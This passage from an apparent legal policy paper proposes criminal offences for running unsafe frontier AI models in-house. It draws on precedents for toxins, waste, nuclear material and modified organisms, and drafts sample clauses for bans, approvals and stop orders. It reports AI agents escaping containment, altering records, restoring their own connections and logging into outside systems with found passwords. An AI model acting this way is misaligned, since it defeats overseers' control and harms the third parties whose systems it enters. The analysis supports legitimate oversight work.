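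No single marker of use covers all the routes to harm. Permissions and outside connections together come closest for agents that attack other systems, and they let staff know in advance which step will turn a test into use. Reliance would need a separate rule. Under these rules, a developer's purpose would matter less, because a developer that opened a connection could not avoid the law by calling the work an experiment.

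### Would the offence discourage testing?

One objection is that developers will test less if a test can lead to prosecution. Kwon and Casper warn that a line drawn too tightly could discourage useful experiments. Criminal law makes this worse, because a developer that tests for hacking ability and finds it has created a record showing that it knew the model was dangerous, while a careless rival that never tested has no such record. The most informative tests would also alarm a jury the most, since they involve running a model without its usual refusals and asking it to do something terrible.

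A containment condition would resolve much of this. The exemption would cover any test, however dangerous the model or bad the results, as long as the developer kept the model under controlled conditions. The definition of those conditions could start from REACH. Under the European Chemicals Agency's guidance, which Pistillo quotes, conditions are controlled if "procedures and measures are in place to minimise or control exposure". The agency's examples are limiting access to qualified people and collecting the waste. For a model, the equivalents would be an isolated network, a small group of authorised staff, effective monitoring and the ability to stop every copy quickly. A developer with these in place could look for the worst results and record them without losing the exemption.

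Like the guidance, a criminal version of the condition should be about the measures a developer takes, not whether they succeed. If any escape ended the exemption, a developer would commit a crime whenever its agents escaped through a flaw that no engineer had known about, and the objection would be right. Instead, the developer would lose protection if it left out precautions that the test plainly needed, or if it learned that containment had failed and carried on.

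OpenAI's position would then depend on what it knew and when. It would not have lost the exemption solely because of an escape on July 8 through an unknown weakness. But staff had let the same test continue after the June 27 alert, and a prosecutor would start with that fact. A jury could assess OpenAI's explanation for continuing the test far more easily than a forecast of a billion dollars in damage.

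The condition can't protect every useful test, because some failures, like those of OpenAI's long-running model, appear only when a model does real work with real connections. The AI Act addresses this by letting providers of some high-risk systems test them in real-world conditions for up to six months, which can be extended by another six, under a plan that the national authority has approved.

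A similar rule for frontier models could let a developer open one connection at a time, with a monitor running and a named person responsible for stopping the trial. Approving a plan for each trial would take time, and few regulators have staff who could judge one. Requiring the developer only to file the plan before starting would take less time and fewer expert staff, and would still create a written record of the test's purpose, what the model could access and what would make the company stop.

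## Existing crimes that are committed entirely inside a workplace or laboratory

A developer that runs an unsafe model without proper containment may not have sold anything or hurt anyone. Criminal law already punishes conduct like this when the danger comes from germs, toxic waste, radioactive material or modified organisms. By contrast, the main criminal penalty in American workplace safety law applies only after an employee has died.

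| Offence | Act | Mental state | Maximum for a first offence | How cases come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological agents, 18 U.S.C. 175(b) | Possessing an agent or toxin that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Knowing | 10 years | Tips, then a search |
| Listed agents, 18 U.S.C. 175b(c) | Possessing a listed agent without registration | Knowing | 5 years | Tips, then a search |
| Hazardous waste, 42 U.S.C. 6928(d) | Treating, storing or disposing of waste without a permit | Knowing | 5 years and $50,000 a day | Inspections, leaks, chance |
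| Nuclear activities, 42 U.S.C. 2272(a) | Possessing or using a reactor or nuclear fuel without a licence | Wilful | 10 years and $10,000 | Licence records, inspections |
| Modified organisms, Great Britain | Working without the required assessment, notice, consent or containment | None | 2 years and an unlimited fine | Notifications, inspections |
| Workplace safety, 29 U.S.C. 666(e) | Violating a safety standard and thereby causing an employee's death | Wilful | 6 months and $10,000 | The employer's report of the death |

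### Germs and toxins

Section 175(b) of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly possess a biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that is not "reasonably justified by a prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose". This is stricter than the research exemptions in most AI bills because the amount has to fit the purpose, so a laboratory with a good reason to keep a little of a toxin could still break the law by keeping a lot. A separate section, 175b, makes it a crime to knowingly possess a germ or toxin on a government list of "select agents" without the required registration, even for genuine research.

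Prosecutors used both sections against Russell Vane, a government analyst in Virginia. In the winter of 2022 to 2023 he extracted ricin, a deadly poison, from castor beans at home. He kept a sample in a test tube in a storage box, according to the Justice Department's *Vienna man pleads guilty to illegally possessing ricin* (2024). He came to the authorities' attention after members of a militia, alarmed by his talk of homemade explosives, told an online news outlet. WTVR (2024) reports that the authorities found castor beans, laboratory equipment and traces of ricin in his laundry room.

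Vane faced four charges, including possession for a non-peaceful purpose. FFXnow's *Vienna man pushed out of militia pleads guilty to having toxin* (2024) describes a plea agreement in which he admitted only unregistered possession and prosecutors dropped the other charges. Barakat's *Military veteran gets time served for making ricin out of 'curiosity'* (2024) reports that prosecutors had concluded he made the toxin essentially out of curiosity. They still asked for more than two years in prison, as a reminder to the public. The judge sentenced him to time served, which included four months in solitary confinement, followed by four months of home confinement and a $5,000 fine. Without the registration offence, the government would have had to persuade a jury that making the toxin out of curiosity did not count as a peaceful purpose.

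An offence defined by a list does not cover anything the list wrongly omits. In 2004 Congress tied section 175b to two numbered sections of the health department's regulations. Three months later the department moved its main list to a different section. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) explains that the move accidentally left ricin out of the offence.

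In 2017, William Gibbs got ricin on himself and drove to a hospital in Georgia. Police found a bottle in his car that tested positive for ricin. A federal judge dismissed the charge of unregistered possession in September 2018 because neither of the sections that the statute cited mentioned ricin. Congress corrected the reference in July 2019. A student who kept ricin in a Georgetown University dormitory had already pleaded guilty to unregistered possession in 2014 and been sentenced to prison. On the judge's reading, possessing unregistered ricin was not a crime at the time of that plea.

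Chemical weapons law instead depends on the person's purpose. In August 2025 a Wisconsin judge sentenced James Morgan to 29 months for possessing chemicals that combine to make chlorine gas, according to the Justice Department's *Wisconsin Man Sentenced for Possessing Chemical Weapon Precursors* (2025). Such chemicals have many lawful uses, but possessing them was a crime because his purpose was not peaceful. An AI offence that depended on purpose would not cover the 2026 break-ins, since there is no sign that the developers wanted their agents to attack anyone.

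### Hazardous waste at a research site

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act makes it a crime to knowingly store hazardous waste without a permit, even if none of it leaks. The penalties in the U.S. Code's *Federal enforcement* also apply to a permit holder that knowingly breaks an important condition of its permit. The EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA)* lists separate offences for falsifying or destroying required records.

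The best comparison with an AI laboratory is the Fourth Circuit case *United States v. Dee* (1990). William Dee, Robert Lentz and Carl Gepp were civilian engineers who developed chemical weapons for the U.S. Army at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The site had a permit to store hazardous waste in three areas, but not in the two plants where the engineers' departments kept chemicals. Some of the charges involved spills or dumping. In one episode, a safety inspector warned that a roof might collapse onto stored chemicals. Nobody moved them, and four months later part of the building fell in and crushed several drums.

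Dee's conviction came closest to punishing storage alone. It concerned a laboratory that had closed in 1978 with its chemicals still inside. Dee and Lentz became responsible for it in 1981, and inspectors warned them several times that the chemicals were a hazard, but they stayed there until 1986. Dee told the court that he had not considered the clean-up a priority. The trial judge put all three men on probation for three years with 1,000 hours of community service.

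The engineers argued that they had not known they were committing a crime. The Fourth Circuit held that the government had to prove they knew the chemicals were hazardous, but not that they knew the law. It reasoned that anyone who handles dangerous materials should expect regulation. Another federal appeals court had earlier held that ordinary employees must also have known, or had reason to know, that the permit was missing. Barrett and Clarke (1991) defend the Fourth Circuit's reading in *Perspectives on the Knowledge Requirement of Section 6928(d) of RCRA*, but they had represented the government in the case.

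Defendants in a trial about an AI model would probably reuse other arguments from the appeal. Dee and Lentz said that they could not "inherit an environmental crime". The court answered that they were guilty of their own failure to act while they were in charge. An executive who takes over a team that is already running an unsafe model would be in a similar position. The engineers also claimed that the chemicals were not waste until they declared them waste, which the court dismissed as self-serving. A developer could similarly insist that a model is still in testing until the company announces that it is in use.

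The act reserves its heaviest penalty, up to 15 years in prison, for "knowing endangerment". The prosecutor has to prove that the accused committed one of the ordinary waste offences and knew it put another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but not that anyone was hurt. For an individual, only his own awareness or belief counts, so a jury may not convict a manager because of what his colleagues knew. But it may consider evidence that he took steps to shield himself from the facts. This rule would be well suited to prosecutions involving a large AI company, where the people who see an alert and the people who can stop a test may work in different teams.

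### Nuclear material and reactors

The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to possess or use a reactor without a licence. A company would need a licence even for a reactor that only powered its own factory. Wilful violations carry up to ten years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Violation of specific sections*, which also covers unlicensed dealings in nuclear fuel. The U.S. Code's *Violation of sections* sets a maximum of two years for wilful breaches of many lesser rules.

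Under the Code of Federal Regulations, companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that hold larger quantities of radioactive material must let its inspectors examine the material, the premises and the records. The NRC also specifies which of its rules carry criminal penalties. For one part of its regulations, *Criminal penalties* lists the sections that a company can break without incurring those penalties. A frontier AI statute could usefully include a similar list, so that engineers would know which mistakes were only administrative violations.

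In September 2024 Mark Kazee of Hawaii pleaded guilty to a record-keeping offence under the Atomic Energy Act. According to the Justice Department's *Hawaii Man Pleads Guilty to Violating the Atomic Energy Act*, he moved equipment containing radioactive material from his licensed employer to an unlicensed company that he partly owned, without recording the transfer. He faced up to two years in prison. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2024) reports that the original indictment also included false statements to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and bank fraud. Because another company received the equipment, the case resembles release more than internal use. Still, he committed the crime by wilfully transferring the material without a record, whether or not anyone was exposed to radiation.

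Another provision of the U.S. Code applies to people who build reactors or supply parts for them. They commit a crime if they knowingly and wilfully break a safety rule and the violation significantly impairs a basic component, or could have done so "if undetected". In the second case, a jury has to decide whether a particular faulty part could have impaired a particular reactor, which is a hypothetical question but a narrow one. An AI offence could be just as narrow, with the jury deciding whether switching off a particular monitor would have let agents reach outside systems.

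Licensing does not work if the regulator approves the wrong applicants. Pillsbury's *Texas sting operation increases focus on radioactive material* reports that government investigators obtained a radioactive materials licence by deception in 2007.

### Genetically modified organisms

Genetics laboratories create hazards that did not exist before, and many of these never leave the building. In Great Britain, the main rules are the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014. "Contained use" includes making, growing, storing and destroying modified organisms behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment.

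Before starting, the laboratory must assess the risk and put the work into one of four classes. It must also notify the authorities before it first uses its premises for such work. Class 1 work, where the risk is nil or negligible, needs little further paperwork. Classes 3 and 4 need official consent in advance. If the work changes significantly, the laboratory must review its assessment.

Breaking these regulations is a crime under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and the prosecutor does not have to prove any mental state. Where a duty extends only to what is "reasonably practicable", the accused must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. Managers are also guilty if the offence happened with their consent or through their neglect. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, can enter a laboratory to check compliance.

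The regulations cover a technique, genetic modification, because scientists keep making new organisms and no official list could name them all. They require the laboratory to classify the result itself. This makes them the best of these precedents for frontier models, since each model is also new. Self-classification has the same weakness as California's risk frameworks, because a careless laboratory can understate the danger. But the British regulator can challenge the assessment, and the riskiest work cannot start without the regulator's agreement.

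### Workplace safety, where somebody has to die

Under the American Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employer who wilfully breaks a safety standard commits a crime only if the violation causes an employee's death. If an employer knowingly leaves a machine unguarded and a worker loses an arm, the act provides only for civil penalties. The act's other offences, such as lying in required documents, do not cover dangerous working conditions.

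The crime also requires a violation of a specific standard or regulation. Violating the act's general duty to keep a workplace free of recognised hazards is not enough, so an employer in a new field may have no specific rule to violate. The person who dies must also be an employee. If the same rule applied to AI, none of the 2026 break-ins would have been criminal, and neither would an accident that killed a thousand people outside the company.

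Requiring a death does make trials simpler, because a death is a definite event, the employer has to report it within eight hours, and the jury does not have to estimate what might have gone wrong. The requirement is reasonable for hazards that injure one or two people at a time, because regulators can learn from each accident, but it makes much less sense for a hazard whose first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

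### What an AI model has in common with these hazards

The biological, waste and nuclear offences depend on a hazard defined in advance, a licence or register, inspectors and physical traces. For frontier models, each of these exists only in part.

No official list names dangerous models. The nearest substitute is a threshold of training computation, which identifies large models rather than unsafe ones. Waste law has a better approach, because a chemical can count as hazardous by failing a test. One of the chemicals at Aberdeen was on no list, but waste with a flash point (roughly, the temperature at which its vapour can catch fire) below 140°F was hazardous by definition. A defence witness measured the chemical's flash point at 154 to 163°F. The jury evidently believed the government, which produced a manufacturer's data sheet that gave 104°F and a form on which Gepp himself had written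 a figure between 61 and 100°F.

A statute could define a dangerous model by its score on a test of hacking ability, and a developer's internal results would then be strong evidence against the developer. But a model's score depends heavily on the tools and instructions that testers give it, and further training can change the score within days, so experts would disagree widely about it.

New York's register will list companies, not models. Inspectors are even scarcer than registers, since California and New York rely on summaries that developers write. The European Commission can evaluate models itself, but perhaps not one that its developer never sells.

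The biggest difference is in the physical traces. At Aberdeen, containers corroded and employees complained about the smell. A model is a file and weighs nothing. Running a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, but an outsider who sees a busy data centre can't tell which model is running there or what it is doing. The detailed evidence is in computer records that the developer keeps, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents managed to alter such records.

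Even with physical hazards, most of these cases did not start with inspectors or physical traces. Militia members talked about Vane, and Gibbs went to hospital. In Arkansas, an anonymous tip led to Jason Clampit, who received eight years for possessing a biological agent. He may also have poisoned a relative, according to the Justice Department's *Winslow Man Sentenced to 8 years in Federal Prison*. Quimbee's *United States v. Dean* describes a production manager whose company hid drums of chromic acid in a pit, where the authorities found them by chance. Aberdeen is the main exception, because inspectors had been reporting problems there for years. In the other cases, the traces mostly confirmed what somebody had already reported or found by chance. The lack of physical traces is therefore somewhat less damaging to an AI offence, and protecting employees who speak up is more important.

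### Is the risk too remote to punish?

A critic could object that such offences punish people too early. Running a model harms nobody by itself. A disaster follows only if the model gets past its limits, finds something to damage and avoids being stopped, and some disasters also require a thief or a careless colleague. Each additional step makes the person who started the model less to blame for the outcome, and means the law will punish more people whose conduct would never have hurt anyone. Vane's lawyers said his ricin was far too crude to use as a weapon, yet he spent months in jail.

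The objection is stronger for AI than for ricin in one respect, because nobody disputes that ricin kills, while the catastrophes described in frontier AI bills are still forecasts. It is much weaker for agents that attack other companies' systems. Such attacks have already happened repeatedly, and they required only an open connection and a failure to stop the agents. A legislature that limited the offence to uncontained agents would be punishing a risk that has already materialised.

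Strict liability makes the objection harder to answer. Suppose a team ran every test it could think of, found nothing wrong and started using the model. If the model later turned out to be dangerous, the team would be guilty even though it had done everything a careful person could do. The threat of punishment could not have made the team more careful, though it might have led them to work on something else.

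The traditional reply comes from public welfare offences, the regulatory crimes that include those in *Dotterweich* and *Park*. The majority in *Dotterweich* reasoned that the dealer is better placed than the public to discover the danger. Where a permit or register exists, the dealer can also avoid guilt by applying. Punishing someone who ignored a known precaution, even if no harm followed, is easier to justify than punishing someone for bad luck.

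This reply justifies punishing people who create a risk but injure no one, but it gives much less support to long prison sentences for people who were not at fault. All the American offences in the table require knowledge or wilfulness. Park was convicted without proof that he knew of the particular violation, but his fine was $50 a count. The British rules allow up to two years in prison without proof of a mental state, though the accused can often raise the defence that they took every reasonably practicable step. None of these precedents would support ten years in prison for an engineer who did not know that a model was dangerous.

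The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Federal agents found an unregistered rifle that someone had modified to fire automatically, and its owner said he did not know it could do so. The crime carried up to ten years in prison. The Court held that the government had to prove he knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun. It had earlier upheld a charge of possessing unregistered hand grenades without proof that the accused knew they were unregistered, because anyone with a grenade knows it is dangerous. The Court reasoned that ordinary guns are different because millions of people own them lawfully.

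To most employees a frontier model is more like the rifle. They use it every day for harmless work and can't tell from using it that it could break into a hospital's network. A model that has scored highly on a hacking test and runs without its usual refusals is closer to the grenade, at least for people who have read the results. An offence with serious penalties should therefore require proof that the accused knew of the dangerous ability or the failed containment, as *Dee* required knowledge that the chemicals were hazardous. At Aberdeen, the inspectors' warnings helped prove that knowledge. In an AI company, the proof would have to come mainly from test reports, security alerts and evidence of who had read them.

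## Three ways to write the offence

A legislature that wants to punish unsafe internal use has to decide who judges whether a model is unsafe. A direct ban leaves that judgment to a jury after the event. An approval rule gives it to a regulator before the developer starts. A stop order gives it to an official while the model is running, and the crime is disobeying the order. Congress received a stop-order bill in July 2026 and a bill combining a direct ban with an approval rule in September.

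| | Direct ban | Use without approval | Breach of a stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Running a dangerous model with outside connections and without required safeguards | Running a model outside containment with no approval in force | Continuing a use that an order has suspended or restricted |
| Mental state | Knowledge of the danger, recklessness about the safeguards | Knowledge that no approval covers the use | Wilfulness, with notice of the order |
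| Persons liable | People with authority to stop the use, and the company | Whoever authorised the use, and the company | Anyone with notice who continues or directs the use, and the company |
| Defences | A filed trial plan, prompt shutdown | Emergency, written official advice | Too little time to comply, an order outside the statute |
| Main weakness | Somebody has to define "unsafe" | Models change faster than regulators approve them | Nothing is criminal until an official knows and acts |

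An invented case helps to compare the three. A developer has an unreleased model that scored very highly on a test of hacking ability. It gives all 3,000 employees access to the model as an agent connected to company code, email and the open internet, and calls this a pilot. An automated monitor checks one action in ten, because checking them all would slow the agents down. On day 10 an engineer sees an alert that some agents have found a password in a colleague's files and used it to log in to a supplier's system. She forwards it to the head of the pilot, who reads it and leaves the agents running until a board demonstration the following week, and nobody is hurt.

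### A direct ban

The federal bill closest to a direct ban is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would prohibit building or deploying a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also lists acquiring and distributing such a system among the prohibited acts.

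*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary of September 3 by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, uses the words "develop or deploy" without explaining whether a company's own use is deployment. This omission matters less than it does in a state law that regulates only deployment. A company that may not build a system can't lawfully have one to use in-house, so the ban on development covers most internal use indirectly.

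It might not cover a system that was lawful when the developer finished it and became superintelligent only after staff gave it better tools. If connecting tools is not development, a prosecutor would have to show that running the system in-house is deployment, which is also disputed under the state laws. The September 3 summary partly avoided this problem because it counted any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. The sponsors' September 23 release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, leaves that phrase out of its definition. It also narrows the definition from a system that matches people across "a broad range" of tasks to one that exceeds them across most.

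In the same release, Casar says the bill would immediately halt other dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". If the operative text matches his description, it would apply to automated AI research. A developer would argue that a model which "leads" a quarter of the research under human supervision is not developing AI instead of humans.

The ban depends on what a system can do, however careful its developer is. It would outlaw a superintelligent system even in a sealed laboratory, but the permanent ban would not cover a weaker agent running unmonitored with a stolen password. Such a rule may suit a technology that nobody should build, but it fits the incidents of 2026 poorly, because they involved models far short of either definition.

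A ban on *unsafe* use has to define safety instead. The tempting shortcut is a general standard, and Congress has one to hand. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July bill, asks outside assessors whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor can write forty pages on that question and recommend improvements. A juror has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the risks of an unreleased model exceed benefits that nobody has seen yet. The sample clause below avoids the question by referring to lists that a regulator would keep:

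> (1) A person with authority to stop the operation of a frontier model commits an offence if
>
> (a) the model operates for its developer's own purposes with live access to systems outside a contained environment;
>
> (b) the model has shown a listed capability, or the developer has not run the listed test for it;
>
> (c) a safeguard listed for that capability is absent or not working; and
>
> (d) the person knows the facts in (a) and (b) and consciously disregards a substantial risk that (c) is true.
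>
> (2) It is a defence that the operation followed a trial plan filed in advance, or that the person stopped it promptly on learning that a safeguard had failed.

The second half of (b) is there so that a developer gains nothing by declining to test. The filed plan is the one suggested earlier for trials with real connections.

The agents had live access from the first morning of the pilot, so calling the work a pilot makes no difference to (a). The hacking score satisfies (b). Whether the company is guilty then depends on the list of safeguards. If the list requires a monitor to check every action, the company was in breach from day 1, and the head of the pilot, who chose to check one action in ten, clearly knew it. If the list only requires "effective monitoring", both sides will call experts and the case could go either way. The engineer is not guilty because he or she had no power to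 stop the agents. A chief executive who could have stopped the pilot with one email isn't guilty either if she never saw the hacking score.

The clause works about as well as its lists, and a regulator that updates them every year would be covering models that developers have already replaced. A ban also works by threatening people with a trial months later. It doesn't stop the AI agents themselves, so if the threat fails, somebody still needs the power to order a shutdown.

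### Running a model without approval

An approval rule moves the argument about safety from the trial to the regulator's earlier review of the developer's application. Experts can argue about the monitor at that stage, and at trial the prosecutor has to prove only that the developer ran the model without approval. Offences of unlicensed possession of germs, waste and nuclear fuel work the same way.

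According to Stan, the Sanders–Casar bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, any company that builds or sells such systems would need a charter. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) adds that each advanced system would need federal approval before deployment.

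A developer that never sells its models would still need a charter, because it builds them. Whether a model used only in-house would also need an approval depends on the meaning of "deploy". If the word means release, the department would license the company but might never review the model its staff use every day. According to the September summary, the department would still monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life. It could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide.

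The FRONTIER Act contains a much weaker rule that does use the right verb. A large frontier developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years, could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The sponsors took the rule almost unchanged from New York, but raised the daily penalty to $10,000. Nobody approves anything, and the sanction is civil. But a drafter could keep the sentence and replace the statement with an approval:

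> (1) A developer must not operate a frontier model for its own purposes outside a contained environment unless an approval in force covers the model, its permissions and its safeguards.
>
> (2) A person who authorises such operation, knowing that no approval covers it, commits an offence.
>
> (3) A developer whose model leaves its permitted systems must suspend the operation and notify the regulator. If the developer does not do both, the approval lapses.

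If the company in the example never applied for approval, the offence is complete when the first employee logs in, and the head of the pilot cannot rely on the monitors as a defence. If it obtained approval for an agent that edits company code, it committed the offence when it gave the agent access to email and the internet. If the regulator approved the whole arrangement, including a monitor that checks one action in ten, then without subsection (3) nobody would have committed a crime, even when the head of the pilot read the alert and did nothing. An approval protects the developer from the regulator's mistakes as well as the developer's own, so the conditions of the approval matter more than the initial decision.

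The offence would also catch people who endangered no one, such as a team that runs a harmless model the day after its approval expired. Two defences would prevent the most unfair convictions, one for using a model in an emergency, such as to contain an attack by another model, and one for relying on written advice from the regulator. The offence would still be close to a paperwork offence, which would justify a fine or a short sentence, and the bill's 20-year maximum would be far too harsh.

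The practical difficulty is that staff may change a model every day. If every change needs a new approval, the regulator becomes part of the company's daily operations. If small changes are exempt, the company will avoid approval by making many of them. The clause needs to list the changes that require approval and set a deadline for the regulator to respond. Whether a missed deadline means approval or refusal is a political choice. Treating it as approval weakens the rule whenever the regulator is short of staff, while treating it as refusal means a staff shortage could unintentionally halt the industry.

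### Breaching a stop order

The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) defines "deploy" by third-party access, as the state laws do, but section 8 names internal use separately, which avoids any dispute over whether "deploy" covers it. Under that section, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, so it would cover a company with one enormous model and no customers.

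The bill defines catastrophic risk using the usual American thresholds for casualties and damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The bill defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". But a risk is present as soon as it exists, even if the disaster it threatens is years away, so read literally, "imminent" adds almost nothing. A developer would argue that Congress must have meant something by the word, and a court would probably agree, but the bill should say explicitly that the harm must be near.

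The order can be limited to particular people, purposes or channels of access, or can apply only while a named safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could let employees keep a coding assistant and forbid only connecting it to the internet. An order must identify the model, describe the dangerous practice with reasonable particularity, set a timetable for compliance and state what would end the order. The developer therefore learns in writing which use of which model is forbidden, whereas a direct ban leaves much of that question to the jury.

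The procedure has two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or without notice if the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the decision, whichever comes first. A developer that asks for a hearing on the first day can therefore end the order about a week sooner.

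The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order on much the same use is still in effect, and must make a written finding that states its factual basis. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must make a fresh finding on the current facts for each renewal. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so a cautious or slow department could lose its power over a dangerous model by letting day 45 pass without issuing a final order.

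An order automatically covers any version the developer makes by modifying the named model's weights, for example through fine-tuning, compression or merging it with another model. It also covers any model developed after the order is served that learned "in substantial part" from the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations. These provisions address the complaint that a check on one day's model is out of date by the next, and they do so better than any other American bill discussed here.

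It still leaves a gap for automated research. If the suspended model wrote its successor's training code but none of its training data, the successor did not learn from that model's outputs in the ordinary sense, and the order might not apply. It is also unclear whether the order covers a successor that was already half trained when the order arrived, since "developed after service" could refer to the start or the end of the work. The Secretary can close either gap by naming the successor, if he knows it exists.

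An order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, as well as anyone who has actual notice and acts in concert with them. An employee who has read the order and keeps the agents running is therefore bound personally. Breach carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million. The civil penalty requires no mental state. The criminal provision applies to a person who "willfully violates" an order, or wilfully directs, induces or procures a violation. The maximum sentence is a fine of $1 million per violation and ten years in prison.

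Those verbs leave out the executive who receives the order, tells nobody and lets the work continue. A prosecutor could argue that silence was itself a wilful violation by somebody bound to comply, but the clause would be better if the order had to name a responsible person:

> A person who has actual notice of an order suspending or restricting the internal use of a frontier model commits an offence by wilfully
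>
> (a) continuing that use;
>
> (b) directing another person to continue it; or
>
> (c) failing to stop it, if the order names that person as responsible for compliance.

Suppose a tip about the pilot reaches the Secretary on day 12, and an order to disconnect the agents arrives on day 13. If the head of the pilot keeps the connection open for the demonstration, she is guilty, and a jury can decide that without expert evidence. She is still guilty if she switches to a copy that the team fine-tuned overnight. If the agents themselves restore their connection, as some of OpenAI's did in July, she is guilty only once she learns of it and leaves the connection open. The company could owe the civil penalty in the meantime. She should have a defence if the timetable gave her too little time to disconnect 3,000 agents safely.

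But nothing that happened before day 13 would be criminal, including her decision on day 10 to ignore the alert. The Secretary might also never make the order, because he would first have to find a real prospect of a billion dollars in damage or dozens of casualties. Agents that log in to one supplier with a found password are committing a cyberattack of sorts. He could point to the hacking score and the open connection as evidence of a larger danger, but the developer would reply that the agents had only logged in. The threshold is so high that the order is a remedy for emergencies, and most careless internal use would never trigger one.

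Critics will also worry that the power belongs to the Secretary, a political appointee who must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need his agreement. A government could use a provisional order to punish a company it disliked, or favour a company by never issuing one against it. The bill's main protection against the first abuse is that section 8 would be the only means by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a threatening phone call from the White House would have no legal force.

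### Whether the accused can challenge the order

Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can review or suspend a provisional one only on a claim that the statute or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose the use of its best model for about six weeks without an ordinary hearing before a judge. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Nobody can contest the final order's validity in a later enforcement action by the government.

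Criminal defendants objected to this kind of arrangement in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). The wartime Emergency Price Control Act let a federal administrator set maximum prices. Anyone who thought a price unlawful could protest to the administrator within 60 days and then go to a special court, but the courts that tried violators could not consider whether the price was lawful. Albert Yakus had sold beef above the limit and had never protested. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction six to three because the special procedure had given him a fair opportunity to challenge the price, and he had not used it. Justice Rutledge dissented, arguing that Congress could not require a court to convict people while forbidding it to consider whether the rule they broke was valid.

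*Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978) narrowed the principle. A demolition company was charged with breaking a federal rule on wetting and removing asbestos before knocking down a building. The Clean Air Act did not allow defendants to challenge an "emission standard" at a criminal trial. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the company could still argue that the rule was not an emission standard. It also accepted that argument, because the rule prescribed a way of working and set no limit on emissions. Justice Powell also doubted whether the act's 30-day limit for challenges was fair to small contractors, who could hardly be expected to read every notice the government published.

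The rule on final orders would probably survive under *Yakus*. The developer gets a hearing and can then go to court, and the order is addressed to it by name, so Powell's concern hardly applies to the company. It may apply to an employee, who has no hearing and could go to prison for disobeying an order that only her employer could contest. *Adamo* suggests that she could still argue at trial that the document was not an emergency order as the act defines one, perhaps because the Secretary signed a final order on day 46, or because the model never reached the computing threshold. She could not argue that the Secretary had weighed the evidence badly.

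Prosecutions for disobeying a provisional order would be harder to defend. The bill allows review of a provisional order only after a final order has been issued, so if the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, it can never be reviewed except on constitutional claims. Yet anyone who wilfully disobeyed it during those 45 days could face ten years in prison. Unlike Yakus, this defendant would have had no court to go to. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), a case about re-entry after deportation, the Supreme Court held that when an administrative decision plays a critical part in a later criminal conviction, there must be some meaningful review of that decision. The right to bring constitutional claims might satisfy this, but a careful drafter wouldn't rely on it. Congress could limit the penalty for breaching a provisional order to the civil one, or let the accused contest the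 order at trial if no court has reviewed it.

Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act requires a court order instead. A judge would then examine the evidence before anybody had to obey, which would remove most of the *Yakus* problem. People who disobey an injunction generally can't argue in their defence that the judge was wrong to grant it, because they could have appealed. A president would also find it harder to pressure a court than a cabinet secretary.

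Going to a judge first would take time, though perhaps less than one would think. Federal judges can already grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, for up to 14 days with one extension, and they sometimes do so within hours. The harder problem is that a judge with no technical staff might have to interpret a hacking score late at night. Officials would also need enough evidence to persuade the judge, and when the danger is inside a company, the company holds most of that evidence. A sensible compromise would let the Secretary act alone for a few days, since six weeks is far longer than an emergency needs, and then require a judge's approval.

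### What the accused must have known, and who stands trial

The pilot shows why the three designs need different mental states. The table is based on a simple ban on operating an unsafe model, without the sample clause's requirement that the accused had authority to stop it.

| Person | Strict liability | Recklessness | Wilfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who gives an agent a harmless task | Could be guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
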